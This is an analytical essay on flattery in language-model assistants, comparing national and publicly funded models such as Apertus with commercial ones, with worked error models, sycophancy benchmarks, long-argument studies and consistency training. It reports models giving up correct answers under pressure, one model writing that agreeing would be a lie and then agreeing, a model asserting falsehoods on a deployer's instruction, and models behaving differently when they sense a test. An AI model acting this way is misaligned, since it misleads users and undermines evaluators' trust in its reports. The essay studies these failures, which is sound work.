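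Some of that rise may not be flattery. A model that can't read a language will choose between two answers more or less at random and score about 50%, close to what Mistral and Sarvam-M scored in the last column. Guessing alone can't explain why several models endorsed more than 70% of dangerous opinions in languages like Khmer. Shah and colleagues blame tokenizers that split text in these languages into too many pieces, but the models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't establish the cause. Whatever the cause, a Khmer speaker would be better off with a model that understands the question, which a regional project can provide.

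### What a different lean is worth

A national model can improve advice even if it flatters as much as the imported ones. Suppose someone asks whether to move an ailing parent into their home, and we score the advice from 0 (choose a care home) to 10 (move the parent in). Given what this person believes they owe their family, sound advice would score 6. Imported models lean 2 points toward the care home, a local model leans 2 points toward moving the parent in, and each has a λ of 1.

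| Adviser | Advice if the user leans toward their own home | Advice if the user leans toward a care home | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported model | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Local model | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Average of both | 7 | 5 | 1 |

The local model is no more accurate than the imported one, yet consulting both cuts the error from 5 to 1. A second imported model with the same lean would leave the error at 5. The user also sees 5 next to 9, or 3 next to 7, and learns that the question is open. As in the earlier examples of opposed leans, this works only if the leans exceed λ.

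The remaining error of 1 is the flattery, and adding more countries' models would not remove it. The example also works only if the local model leans the other way. The surveys suggest that few local models do on moral values, so a developer who wants one may have to recruit local people to write the example dialogues and rate the answers, then check the model against local opinion.

### A company's slant or a government's?

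One objection to national models is that a government that commissions a model can also decide what it may say. A company that slants its model's answers has rivals who gain by exposing it, but a government can require the same slant from every company in its territory. Chinese regulation is the clearest example, but American federal buyers now set terms for political neutrality too, and a future government could interpret "neutral" to suit itself.

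Defenders reply that users can compare models across borders. A model with a fixed lean shows everyone the same slant, so a journalist who asks a Chinese and an American model about the same protest can publish the difference for any reader to check. Buyl and colleagues doubt that a neutral model is possible. They draw on the political philosopher Chantal Mouffe, who argued that a democracy should let opposed views compete openly rather than pretend to be above them. On this view, several models with known slants are safer than one that everyone believes is impartial.

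The reply works for people who can reach foreign models and have some reason to be suspicious. It is weaker for a Lao speaker with only one usable model, or for anyone whose government blocks the others. Its strength also depends on the kind of censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* separates outright refusal from evasive answers. Users can see from a refusal that they need to look elsewhere, but they may not notice when a smooth answer leaves something out.

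Models from different countries do not always take different positions. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral were the only models tested that supported Chinese construction of artificial islands. Mistral's support may not be stable, since it reversed its stance on 11 topics when the researchers reworded the question.

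A model can also inherit a slant from the base model it is built on. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that products built on DeepSeek's freely available model can inherit its censorship without their users knowing. The evidence on this is mixed. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to DeepSeek-R1. The model's answers diverged from those of other models, but the answers from a copy hosted by Amazon did not, which suggests that the divergence comes from something DeepSeek adds around the model. Earlier research cited in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* found that R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to models trained on its outputs, which suggests that the censorship is in the model itself. A government that builds on another country's base model should therefore test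 the finished model on the subjects that country's government censors. It would also need a reversal test to check for flattery.

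## Would a publicly funded model flatter less?

Governments pay for many of the national models, and public money might change more than a model's language or values. A university or public agency doesn't need subscribers, so it may have less reason to please the people who use its model. The argument has four steps:

1. Commercial providers gain when people use their assistants more and enjoy them.
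2. Training an assistant for use and enjoyment rewards flattery.
3. A public body would not share these goals.
4. A public body's model would therefore flatter less.

Commercial providers clearly gain when people use their models, and Meta found that new users who gave its chatbot more hearts were more likely to keep using it. It is less certain whether users enjoy flattery, because the two largest studies of their preferences seem to disagree. Commercial training probably rewards some flattery, but not as much as possible.

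A public body could easily share the goal of pleasing users. A parliament deciding whether to renew the budget will want to know how many people use the service and whether they like it. Suppose again that users most enjoy agreement at level 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, while sound advice requires 3. If a funder penalises the squared distance from each, and gives sound advice w times the weight of enjoyment, the service does best at

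(6 + 3w) / (1 + w)

Public ownership changes the level of flattery only if it changes w, the weight the funder gives to sound advice relative to satisfaction. A funder that considers only satisfaction (w = 0) chooses flattery level 6, the same as a company would. Equal weights give 4.5, and even weighting sound advice three times as heavily as satisfaction gives 3.75.

Even a public body with the right goals could end up with a flattering model if it trains on other developers' data.

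### What advocates of public AI propose

One of the best-known proposals is the "AI Public Option" from the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they call for federal or state governments to establish models run by public institutions under democratic control. Companies would have to match or beat the public model to win customers, as private insurers would with a public option in healthcare. An earlier essay, *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, adds that a public model would let citizens influence ethical decisions, such as whether to train on copyrighted works.

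This kind of baseline would reduce flattery only if customers chose assistants for their candour.

Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) argue for something broader in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper. Lockwood, a critic of such proposals, quotes their definition, which combines public ownership and operation of cloud infrastructure, data and model development with regulation like that applied to public utilities. According to the Economic Security Project, the paper presents reliance on unrestricted AI monopolies as a danger to national security. The regulation could do more than the public model to reduce flattery, because a regulator could require reversal tests for the commercial assistants that most people use.

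According to the AI Now Institute, the software non-profit Mozilla uses "public AI" to mean an ecosystem of projects that promote public goods, public participation and public benefit. The policies in Mozilla's report include funding for open infrastructure and research, antitrust action, financial incentives for public AI and protections for workers (Tech Brew, 2024).

### How Switzerland built Apertus

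In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) present Switzerland's Apertus as an alternative to corporate AI. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Swisscom (2025), a telecoms company and partner in the project, reports that the centre contributed over 10 million GPU hours and that the ETH Board, which oversees the universities, provided further funding.

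*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which the team made in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens of openly available text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English, and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. They also published the training code, scripts for rebuilding the data, and copies of the model from many points during training.

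The team relied much more on others when it turned this model into an assistant. It used about 4.2 million training examples, nearly all from existing open collections. Almost 300,000 came from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Only 226, or about one in 18,500, concerned the Swiss AI Charter, the team's own rules for how the model should behave.

For the preference stage, the team took prompts from an open American collection and used a classifier to separate the ideologically controversial ones from the rest. It added more prompts to the controversial group, including some from PRISM. Models from Meta and Alibaba then answered the prompts in both groups, alongside Apertus itself. The team scored the two groups' answers differently:

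| Prompts | Number | What scored the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary topics | 380,537 | An outside reward model trained on 26 million preference comparisons |
| Ideologically controversial topics | 72,698 | Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which rated how well each answer followed the Charter |

Apertus is publicly owned, but much of its training signal came from the same sources as other models'. A reward model trained on preferences, the usual source of pressure to agree, scored the answers to 84% of the prompts.

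The training method, quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), could also enlarge a small bias toward agreement. It rewards each answer by its rank, the share of ten of the model's own answers that score no higher. Suppose four of the ten agree with a mistaken user, six correct the user, and the reward model scores each agreeing answer 0.01 higher than each correction. With β = 2, ordinary RLHF would raise agreement from 40% to only 40.5%. QRPO would give every agreeing answer a reward of 1 and every correction 0.6, and that gap of 0.4 would raise agreement to about 60%. In practice, answers also differ in quality, and those differences would often outweigh a gap as small as 0.01. Ranking also has an advantage, because it caps the reward for flattery at 1, however highly the reward model scores it.

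### Principles and ratings

The Charter may be the more promising part of the Swiss approach. Its eleven articles draw on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. None mentions flattery, but some clauses could discourage it by putting factual correctness before style and asking the assistant to revise its conclusions when it receives stronger evidence. Other clauses could encourage it. One rules out "paternalistic interventions", which a judge might take as a reason to support someone's plan to resign.

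Hernández-Cano and colleagues asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. On average, 97.3% of those who took a side said yes, but few people would object to clear, accurate and useful answers. The residents also ranked the articles by importance, which is more informative. They put the article on verified facts and sound reasoning first by a wide margin.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that people widely value truthfulness in principle, but their preference signals can also reward agreement. A developer who trains on people's stated principles might therefore get a more candid model than one who trains on the same people's ratings. Nobody seems to have tested this by training one version of Apertus on each.

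The Swiss team has since moved toward ratings. In September 2026 it announced a partnership with Proton, a Swiss privacy company whose assistant, Lumo, offers Apertus 1.5 as one of its models. The researchers will use feedback volunteered by users to develop Apertus. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) quotes the project's co-leader, Imanol Schlag, as saying that feedback from real use was the one ingredient open models had lacked.

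This suggests that a public body can also have a use for users' approval. The Swiss researchers don't need subscribers, but they want a better model, and feedback is a convenient way to learn what to improve. Its effect on flattery will depend on which feedback they use for training. Reports of mistakes in Romansh grammar should do no harm, but users' ratings of advice about their own lives are the kind most likely to reward agreement.

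### Do non-commercial models flatter less?

Two studies report sycophancy scores for models whose developers have no subscribers to please. Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, both from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and SmolLM3, from the company Hugging Face. Tülu 3 is built on a Meta base model. The table shows scores for the finished models, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy.

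| Model | Gave up correct answers when challenged | Agreed with the user's stated opinion | Flattered users about personal matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 67.9% | 93.5% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 (8B) | 45.7% | 93.5% | 74.0% |
| SmolLM3 (3B) | 42.6% | 91.7% | 74.5% |

Hugging Face's SmolLM3 scored lowest on two of the three tests and almost tied for lowest on the other. Hugging Face also gives its model away, so the results don't fairly compare public and commercial incentives. They are better evidence that a model can become very sycophantic without a developer who profits from it. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions even rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in its last stage of training, which rewards answers that a computer can check.

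Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced the development of 30 open models, including Apertus, through training. They used 240 short moral stories and wrote the model's first verdict themselves, so that every model started from the same verdict on each story. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The score is how much more often the opinion reversed the verdict than the neutral remark did.

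For the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, the opinion added 10 percentage points after pretraining, 27 after training on example dialogues and 30 in the finished model. Most of the increase came during training on the borrowed dialogues. Huang and Cai caution that several things change at once between stages, so they can't identify the cause. The finished model's verdicts on individual stories depended heavily on whether the prompt listed "wrong" or "acceptable" first, but the averages include both orders.

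Before any training as an assistant, OLMo 3's base model scored 54 on the same test, and its user-dependent agreement, λ, was 42 points out of a possible 50. Later training moved its score by at most about 15 points in either direction, so the finished OLMo 3 assistants still yielded more than Apertus. Two non-commercial projects can evidently produce very different results.

In Huang and Zhang's similar test of commercial assistants, the increases ranged from none in Claude Opus 5 to 38 points in GPT-5 mini. Apertus's 30-point increase is within that range. The comparison is rough because the commercial models, unlike Apertus, had given their own first verdicts, and they are also much more capable. Still, these results don't suggest that public funding has made Apertus unusually candid.

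The Swiss team did one informal check in which testers asked Apertus questions that assumed false medical beliefs, such as why wine baths cure colds. Apertus mostly did not confirm these beliefs, and the team judged it better at this than other open models, though it did worse in less widely used languages. The team acknowledged that this risk needs more systematic testing.

### What a candid public model would need

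A public funder could start by setting separate goals for the service and its advice. Satisfaction scores are useful for finding out whether the assistant is slow or hard to understand, but they shouldn't influence which advice the model learns to give. The budget also shouldn't depend on how many hours people spend using the assistant.

Publishing the instructions for raters and AI judges would let outsiders look for rules that favour flattery. Apertus already does much of this, because anyone can read the Charter and the exact wording given to the judge. The Swiss AI Initiative plans to revise the Charter with wider public participation. It could usefully add a rule that the assistant should keep its conclusion when a user objects without new evidence.

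A new rule alone would not be enough, because the judge only compares answers to the same question. It scores each answer separately, then ranks the best five in pairs. If an assistant tells each partner in a quarrelling couple that they are right, each answer can look reasonable by itself. The judge would need to see both answers together and mark them down when they contradict each other.

A public model also needs published flattery tests for every version in use, because the developer often doesn't run the assistant. The non-profit service Public AI offers Apertus to the public, and the organisation Current AI built a chatbot on it in seven weeks. Petersen reports in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* that EPFL does not operate that chatbot. Each operator can add its own instructions and training, and may have its own reasons to please users.

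Tests of one version of a model may reveal little about another. Huang and Cai found that models trained from the same base often give in to users on different questions. Testing the previous training stage of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model identified 90% of the questions on which users could most easily sway Tülu 3, while testing a different company's model from the same base identified only 50%. Publishing the weights of each version helps because outsiders can then test them all. Huang and Cai could trace Apertus's sycophancy through its training only because the Swiss team had published the intermediate copies.

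### Cost and quality

Training a large model is expensive, and taxpayers may not think the result is worth it. The journalist François Pilet found that Apertus had produced a made-up history of Chillon Castle. SwissCommunity quotes his complaint that the universities had spent ten million Swiss francs on "a modern art performance" while tripling fees for foreign students.

One reply is that a government can address flattery without paying for a whole model. It could fund a large open collection of example dialogues of candid advice, along with reversal tests in many languages. Apertus, OLMo and SEA-LION all rely on shared material, so one good collection could improve several models. Commercial developers could use it too.

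The quality gap is a harder objection to answer. Before its training as an assistant, the larger Apertus model averaged 67.5% on tests of general language understanding, about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (67.3%) and a little below Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B (69.8%). But Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the original version remains well behind similar open models in programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that uses Apertus, estimates that it launched two years behind the best American models.

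Part of the gap comes from the team's principles. In one of its experiments, removing training examples without suitable licences lowered average scores by roughly 6%. In July, the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) announced an improved version, Apertus 1.5. The Zurich agency Liip told Ibrahim that this version follows instructions better and more readily declines to answer when it lacks information, but still keeps to its sources less well than commercial models do.

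A publicly funded assistant that knew less could flatter more, even if its developers had better motives. Defenders of a public model can point out that avoiding flattery takes different skills from writing software, but the two are not entirely separate. Models are easier to sway on questions they answer inconsistently, and a weaker model is likely to be unsure more often.

### Will people use it?

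Apertus has passed four million downloads, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derivative versions. The Swiss canton of Ticino, for example, is adopting it to translate administrative documents. Downloads are a poor measure of use, and the team told ti&m that it can't fully track who uses an open model. Lavrovsky says Apertus is a foundation for others to build on and was never meant to rival ChatGPT.

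A small audience limits the direct benefit. If commercial assistants have a λ of 1, a public one has a λ of 0.5, and 2% of people use the public one, the average across all users falls only from 1 to 0.99. If companies were embarrassed by the public model's published test results and reduced their own λ by 5%, the average would fall to about 0.94. Most of the benefit would then go to people who don't use the public model, which is close to what Schneier and Sanders have in mind. This indirect benefit depends on journalists, employers and regulators paying attention to the tests, because users who enjoy agreement may not.

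### Who would control it?

A government that pays for a model can put pressure on the people who run it. Users could then all get answers with the same political slant, as already happens with some national models. The pressure could also lead to flattery, because a minister who wants the service to be popular before an election has much the same reason to please users as a company does.

An institution can be called independent and still be subject to political influence. Congress created the US National Science Foundation in 1950 as an "independent agency" without defining the term. In a paper summarised by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Asad Ramzanali traces a long history of political influence at the foundation and argues that the current administration has turned it into a crisis. He considers three remedies: relying on oversight and public pressure, writing protections into law,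 and splitting the foundation into an ordinary agency and a non-profit outside government.

All three could apply to a public model. A law could give overseers long, staggered terms, so that no single government appoints most of them, and could fix the budget for several years at a time. A non-profit outside government could run the flattery tests and publish the results without a minister's approval. Open weights add some protection, since a university could keep an earlier version running if a government ordered changes to the official one. Open weights are less useful to ordinary users, who would probably stay with the official version and might not notice the change.

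## Do many differing models help more than one that resists pressure?

People who call for more plural AI often confuse two properties of a model. One is a difference in fixed lean, d. The other is firmness, which means keeping a view when the user pushes without new evidence, and it corresponds to a low λ. National and public models may add advisers with different views, but a model with an unusual view can still be pliable, meaning that it drops the view as soon as a user objects. A model can also be firm while sharing its rivals' views.

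### Five models, four cases

Suppose a user asks five models for advice and averages their answers. Under the error model used earlier, the mean squared error of that average depends on both how much the models differ and how well they resist pressure.

| | Pliable (λ = 1) | Firm (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Same lean | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Different leans | 1.2 | 0.2 |

For the user who is thinking of resigning, sound advice scores 5 and higher scores favour leaving. If all five models lean 1 point toward resigning and are pliable enough to shift 1 point toward what the user wants, a user who wants to leave gets a 7 from each model. A user who wants to stay gets a 5, which is right only because the flattery cancels the lean. The squared errors are 4 and 0, for an average of 2.

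If the models still lean that way but resist pressure, both users get the answer 6 all five times. The error is 1, and four of the five consultations add nothing.

Five models with different leans partly correct one another, and their average is typically off by about 0.45 points. If it is off toward resigning, pliable models give an average of 6.45 to the user who wants to leave and 4.45 to the one who wants to stay, for a mean squared error of 1.2. Firm models give both users an average of 5.45, for a mean squared error of 0.2, and any disagreement the users see among these models is real.

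So with these numbers, one firm model (1.0) does slightly better than five differing flatterers (1.2). Adding more flatterers never quite closes the gap. But the result depends on how large the leans are. One completely firm model beats n differing pliable ones only if

λ² > σ²·(1 − 1/n)

where λ is the pliable models' flattery and σ² the variance of the leans. If σ² were 4, the firm model's error would be 4 and the five flatterers' only 1.8. A model that was merely half as pliable as the others, with a λ of 0.5, would have an error of 1.25 in the original example and lose narrowly.

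The figures in the table also depend on the different leans being independent. With a correlation of 0.4, the bottom row would rise to 1.52 and 0.52. The table covers only the error in one person's advice. A single firm model that leans toward resigning nudges everyone who asks it in the same direction, and no user can argue it out of a mistake. That is a good reason to want differing models even where the firm model does better in the table.

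### Measuring firmness

TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes a test anyone can try. The presenter asked ChatGPT for the capital of Australia, and it correctly answered Canberra. He then asked if it was sure, said he was pretty sure it was Sydney, and finally said he was getting frustrated and wanted it to admit he was right. The challenges escalate from doubt to a stated opinion to emotional pressure, and a model can keep its answer under one kind of challenge but change it under another.

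Before testing whether a model defers to a wrong opinion, researchers have to check that it knew the answer, or they will mistake guessing for deference. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only questions that a model answers correctly twice, the second time with the options swapped, and then counts how many of those answers the model changes when given a wrong opinion. In all three models tested, stating the opinion over several rounds changed more answers than stating it once.

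The timing of the pressure also matters. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) applies the same pressure either in the opening question or after the model has written out its reasoning and answer. The second version tests whether a user can talk the model out of that answer.

Some movement toward a user's view is reasonable, because users are sometimes right. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer to a yes-or-no question, and users are right about such questions 70% of the time. One user's disagreement should lower its confidence to about 63%, which is not enough to change the answer. If the same user repeats the claim, the repetition adds no evidence, so the model's confidence should stay at 63%. If the model counted the repetition as a second independent opinion, its confidence would fall to 42% and it would switch answers.

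A model that never changed its answer would pass all these tests and be a terrible adviser. Someone who adds that they have a signed contract elsewhere should get different advice about resigning. A fair test therefore mixes baseless objections with good corrections, and compares how often the model accepts each. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Model | Accepts good corrections | Gives in to baseless objections | Difference (points) |
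|---|---|---|---|
| Pushover | 95% | 90% | 5 |
| Stubborn | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| Sound | 90% | 10% | 80 |

A test that used only baseless objections would rank the stubborn model first. The public *Alignment Leaderboard* tests both whether models avoid sycophancy and whether they accept corrections gracefully.

### What happens after twenty-five turns

Most tests stop after a few objections. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with an unshakeable false belief and argue with each assistant for up to 25 turns. It wrote every message in response to the assistant's last reply, choosing from 23 kinds of fallacy and plain pushback. A hundred conversations began with a question that assumed something false, and another hundred with a request for advice that rested on a stereotype. The assistant "collapsed" if it asserted the false belief as a general truth in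 its own voice.

| Model | False facts, within 5 turns | False facts, within 25 | Stereotypes, within 5 | Stereotypes, within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, then gave in at turn 12. In its written reasoning for that turn, it described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed where the model gave in, so a better-informed model would not necessarily have held out longer.

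Assistants weakened their position on 44% of the turns that used an emotional appeal, compared with 20% for faulty logic and 22% for plain pushback. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when an assistant was already weakening its position.

These figures probably overstate what happens in ordinary use, since few people argue with a model about traffic lights for 25 turns. They also include questions on which the model never gave the correct position, at most 8 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and judged the replies, including its own, though a human checker agreed with 88 of 100 verdicts. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

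The table suggests, as a rough estimate, that using models from different companies offers decent protection when a user pushes briefly, but much less when the user persists. If each model gave in independently of the others, a user who argued with all four about a false fact for five turns each would have a 3% chance of winning them all over. After 25 turns each, the chance would be 43%. The true chances are likely higher, because some beliefs are probably harder for every model to resist.

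### Companies' scores and outside tests

Companies' own reports are more encouraging. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in Claude Sonnet 5's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, that sycophancy had improved markedly since Sonnet 4.6. Yet Sonnet 5 abandoned the facts in 74% of Tang and colleagues' long arguments, so a model can flatter less in typical conversations and still give in during long ones.

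Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Another Claude model probed the new model in about 4,100 sessions, and a judge model scored its behaviour, including unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. The new model was less sycophantic overall than earlier Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that the audit was mostly in English and had limited coverage of very long conversations.

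The same card reports a weakness that a test of user pressure would miss. The model more often followed instructions from the business deploying it to assert things it could identify as false, when it rated the harm as low. A company could therefore build an assistant that makes false claims on instruction, even from a model that resists user pressure fairly well.

Such scores allow comparisons between one company's models, but comparing rival companies' models requires a common test. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it tested except OpenAI's o3. In its GPT-5 system card the same year, OpenAI claimed significant advances in minimizing sycophancy.

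That October, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that runs simulated conversations with any company's model. In Anthropic's first published results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest sycophancy score, about 0.007. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 3 had the highest, about 0.038. Sonnet 4.5 therefore differed from Opus 3 about as much as it did from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and newer models.

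It isn't clear that the industry as a whole is becoming less sycophantic. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports on a Stanford study that tracked models' known weaknesses over the years. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy got worse. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend. The findings may differ partly because the tests count different things. Klem and Peters point out that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of a set of models on one benchmark, which mostly measures agreement on facts, and the least on another, which is based on personal conflicts.

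### The same model in an app and through its programming interface

Most studies test models through an application programming interface (API), the connection developers use to build products. One review cited by Klem and Peters found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on APIs. Most people instead use an app or website, where the company adds its own instructions and other features.

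Klem and Peters presented the same personal conflicts to four companies' models from each side. They counted four behaviours: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's account, and telling both sides of a conflict that they were not at fault. The table pools all four behaviours.

| Model | Flattering replies through the API | Flattering replies in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
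| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Claude had the lowest rate through the API but only the third lowest in the app, and DeepSeek went from the highest rate to the second lowest, so anyone who chose an assistant from the API results could have chosen badly. The largest increases in the apps were in how often Claude softened criticism (31 points) and how often ChatGPT accepted the user's account (30 points). Some softening is tact, but it is much harder to excuse siding with both parties to a conflict, which ChatGPT did 24 points more often in its app.

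The researchers repeated each app prompt three times, starting a new conversation each time, and nearly all the differences appeared every time. They could not tell which app features caused the differences. Possible causes include hidden instructions to be warm and routing, in which an app passes some messages to a different model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's apps sent messages flagged by safety filters to Claude Opus 4.8, while the API refused to answer them.

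A model is sometimes less flattering in its app than through the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, compared OpenAI's models in 20-turn conversations, many of them about delusions or conspiracies. On a scale with a maximum of 3, GPT-4o's sycophancy averaged 1.98 through the API and 1.66 in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 scored almost the same in both. The paper also found that results from the same API model changed within two months. A score for resisting pressure therefore describes one product at one time, and a company can undo gains from training by rewriting the instructions in its app.

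### Training a model not to yield

Consistency training is one of the most direct ways to lower λ. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) record a model's answer to a question, add a line in which the user favours a wrong answer, and train the model to respond as it did without that line. Another version trains the model's internal activity, instead of its words, to match what it was without the user's opinion.

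Both versions reduced sycophancy in Google's Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training on the model's own words did so without lowering its accuracy on ordinary questions. Using answers written by an older, weaker model gave worse results almost everywhere.

In the error model, the method pulls the answers d + λ and d − λ toward d, the answer the model gives when the prompt includes no opinion. This removes flattery but keeps the model's lean, so five models with different leans could all stay different after this training. It also keeps any mistakes the model makes without pressure.

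Consistency training can backfire if a model's unprompted answers are already flattering. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to confirm users' correct arithmetic until they confirmed wrong arithmetic too, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Only a quarter of the runs reduced sycophancy, and the method based on the models' internal activity raised it by 19 points on average. The same methods usually reduced other faults, such as cheating on tests. Africa and Mani suggest that flattery is such a stable habit that methods rewarding stability reinforce it.

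The two studies are compatible because Irpan and colleagues started with models that mostly answered well when no opinion was present, whereas Africa and Mani deliberately started with sycophantic ones. In Africa and Mani's comparison of Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in the versions without assistant training and had almost no effect in the versions with it. A developer should therefore reduce flattery by other means first, then use consistency training to make the improvement hold under pressure, and test again afterwards.

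Firmness can have other drawbacks. Irpan and colleagues measured sycophancy with users who suggested wrong answers, so a model that ignored users' suggestions entirely would have scored well. Anthropic's cards also track "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. These increased slightly in Sonnet 5 as sycophancy fell, and Mythos 5.1 was less warm and more of a wet blanket than Mythos 5. The cards don't show that firmness caused this, but a company that penalizes agreement could easily teach its model to discourage someone who needs to hear that their plan to leave a bad job is sound.

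### Would a common test make models more alike?

If every company's models had to pass the same test of resisting pressure, they might all get better at resisting it. They might also become more alike, particularly if the test came with an answer key or one company's model judged all the replies. Companies would then train toward the same answers, and the judging model's biases would spread to the others.

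Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much the test reduces flattery. Suppose it is applied to five differing, pliable models, whose error is 1.2. If it made them completely firm but gave them all the same lean, the error would fall to 1.0. If it gave them the same lean but only halved their flattery, the error would rise to 1.25, and users would be better off without the test. If the models became completely firm and kept their different leans, the error would fall to 0.2.

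This is a reason to hold all models to the same standard on yielding to pressure while leaving them free to differ in their views. Testers could use the reversal test and mark a model down for any unjustified change in its advice. They wouldn't need to decide whether the user ought to resign, whereas a company would have to decide that to apply Shapira and colleagues' penalty for agreeing with false views. One model could favour caution and another boldness, and both could pass.

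Testing models on factual questions requires an answer key, but it does no harm if they all converge on the correct answers. The differences worth protecting are on close calls and questions of value, so a standard could require correct answers on settled facts and only stable answers elsewhere. It would have to test both, because firmness learned on one subject evidently doesn't carry over fully to another. The four models in Tang and colleagues' study resisted stereotypes better than false facts, which the researchers attribute to training against endorsing stereotypes. A model that holds firm on the capital of Australia may therefore still give in to pressure on a question about someone's marriage.

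A common standard would also give companies something definite to act on. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that personality and behaviour problems should be able to block a launch (quoted in Willison, 2025). Without an agreed measure, each company decides for itself how much flattery is too much.

One objection is that a standard for when a model should yield can't be neutral about views, because someone has to decide what counts as new evidence. If a user replies that their faith forbids divorce, some judges would call that a relevant reason and others mere insistence. Using judges with different outlooks and scoring only the cases on which they agree would reduce the problem, but it would also remove many of the hard cases from the test.

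Another problem is that companies would train for the test, and flattery would take forms that it doesn't count. Tang and colleagues saw how this might happen when one assistant advised a traveller to act as if Vietnamese people were thieves. The assistant never asserted the stereotype, so it did not collapse. A good test would have to judge the advice as well as the stated opinion.

Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test. The main example in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) is Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, Anthropic's analysis linked the model's internal awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post argues that Anthropic gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If models are firmer when they detect a test, a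 shared standard would certify them as firmer than they are with users.

Testers could make their tests harder to detect by asking ordinary-looking questions in the consumer apps through ordinary accounts. Klem and Peters have published software that does most of this. This method would test the product people use, but companies' defences against automated accounts can interrupt it, so a standard might have to require companies to allow the testing.
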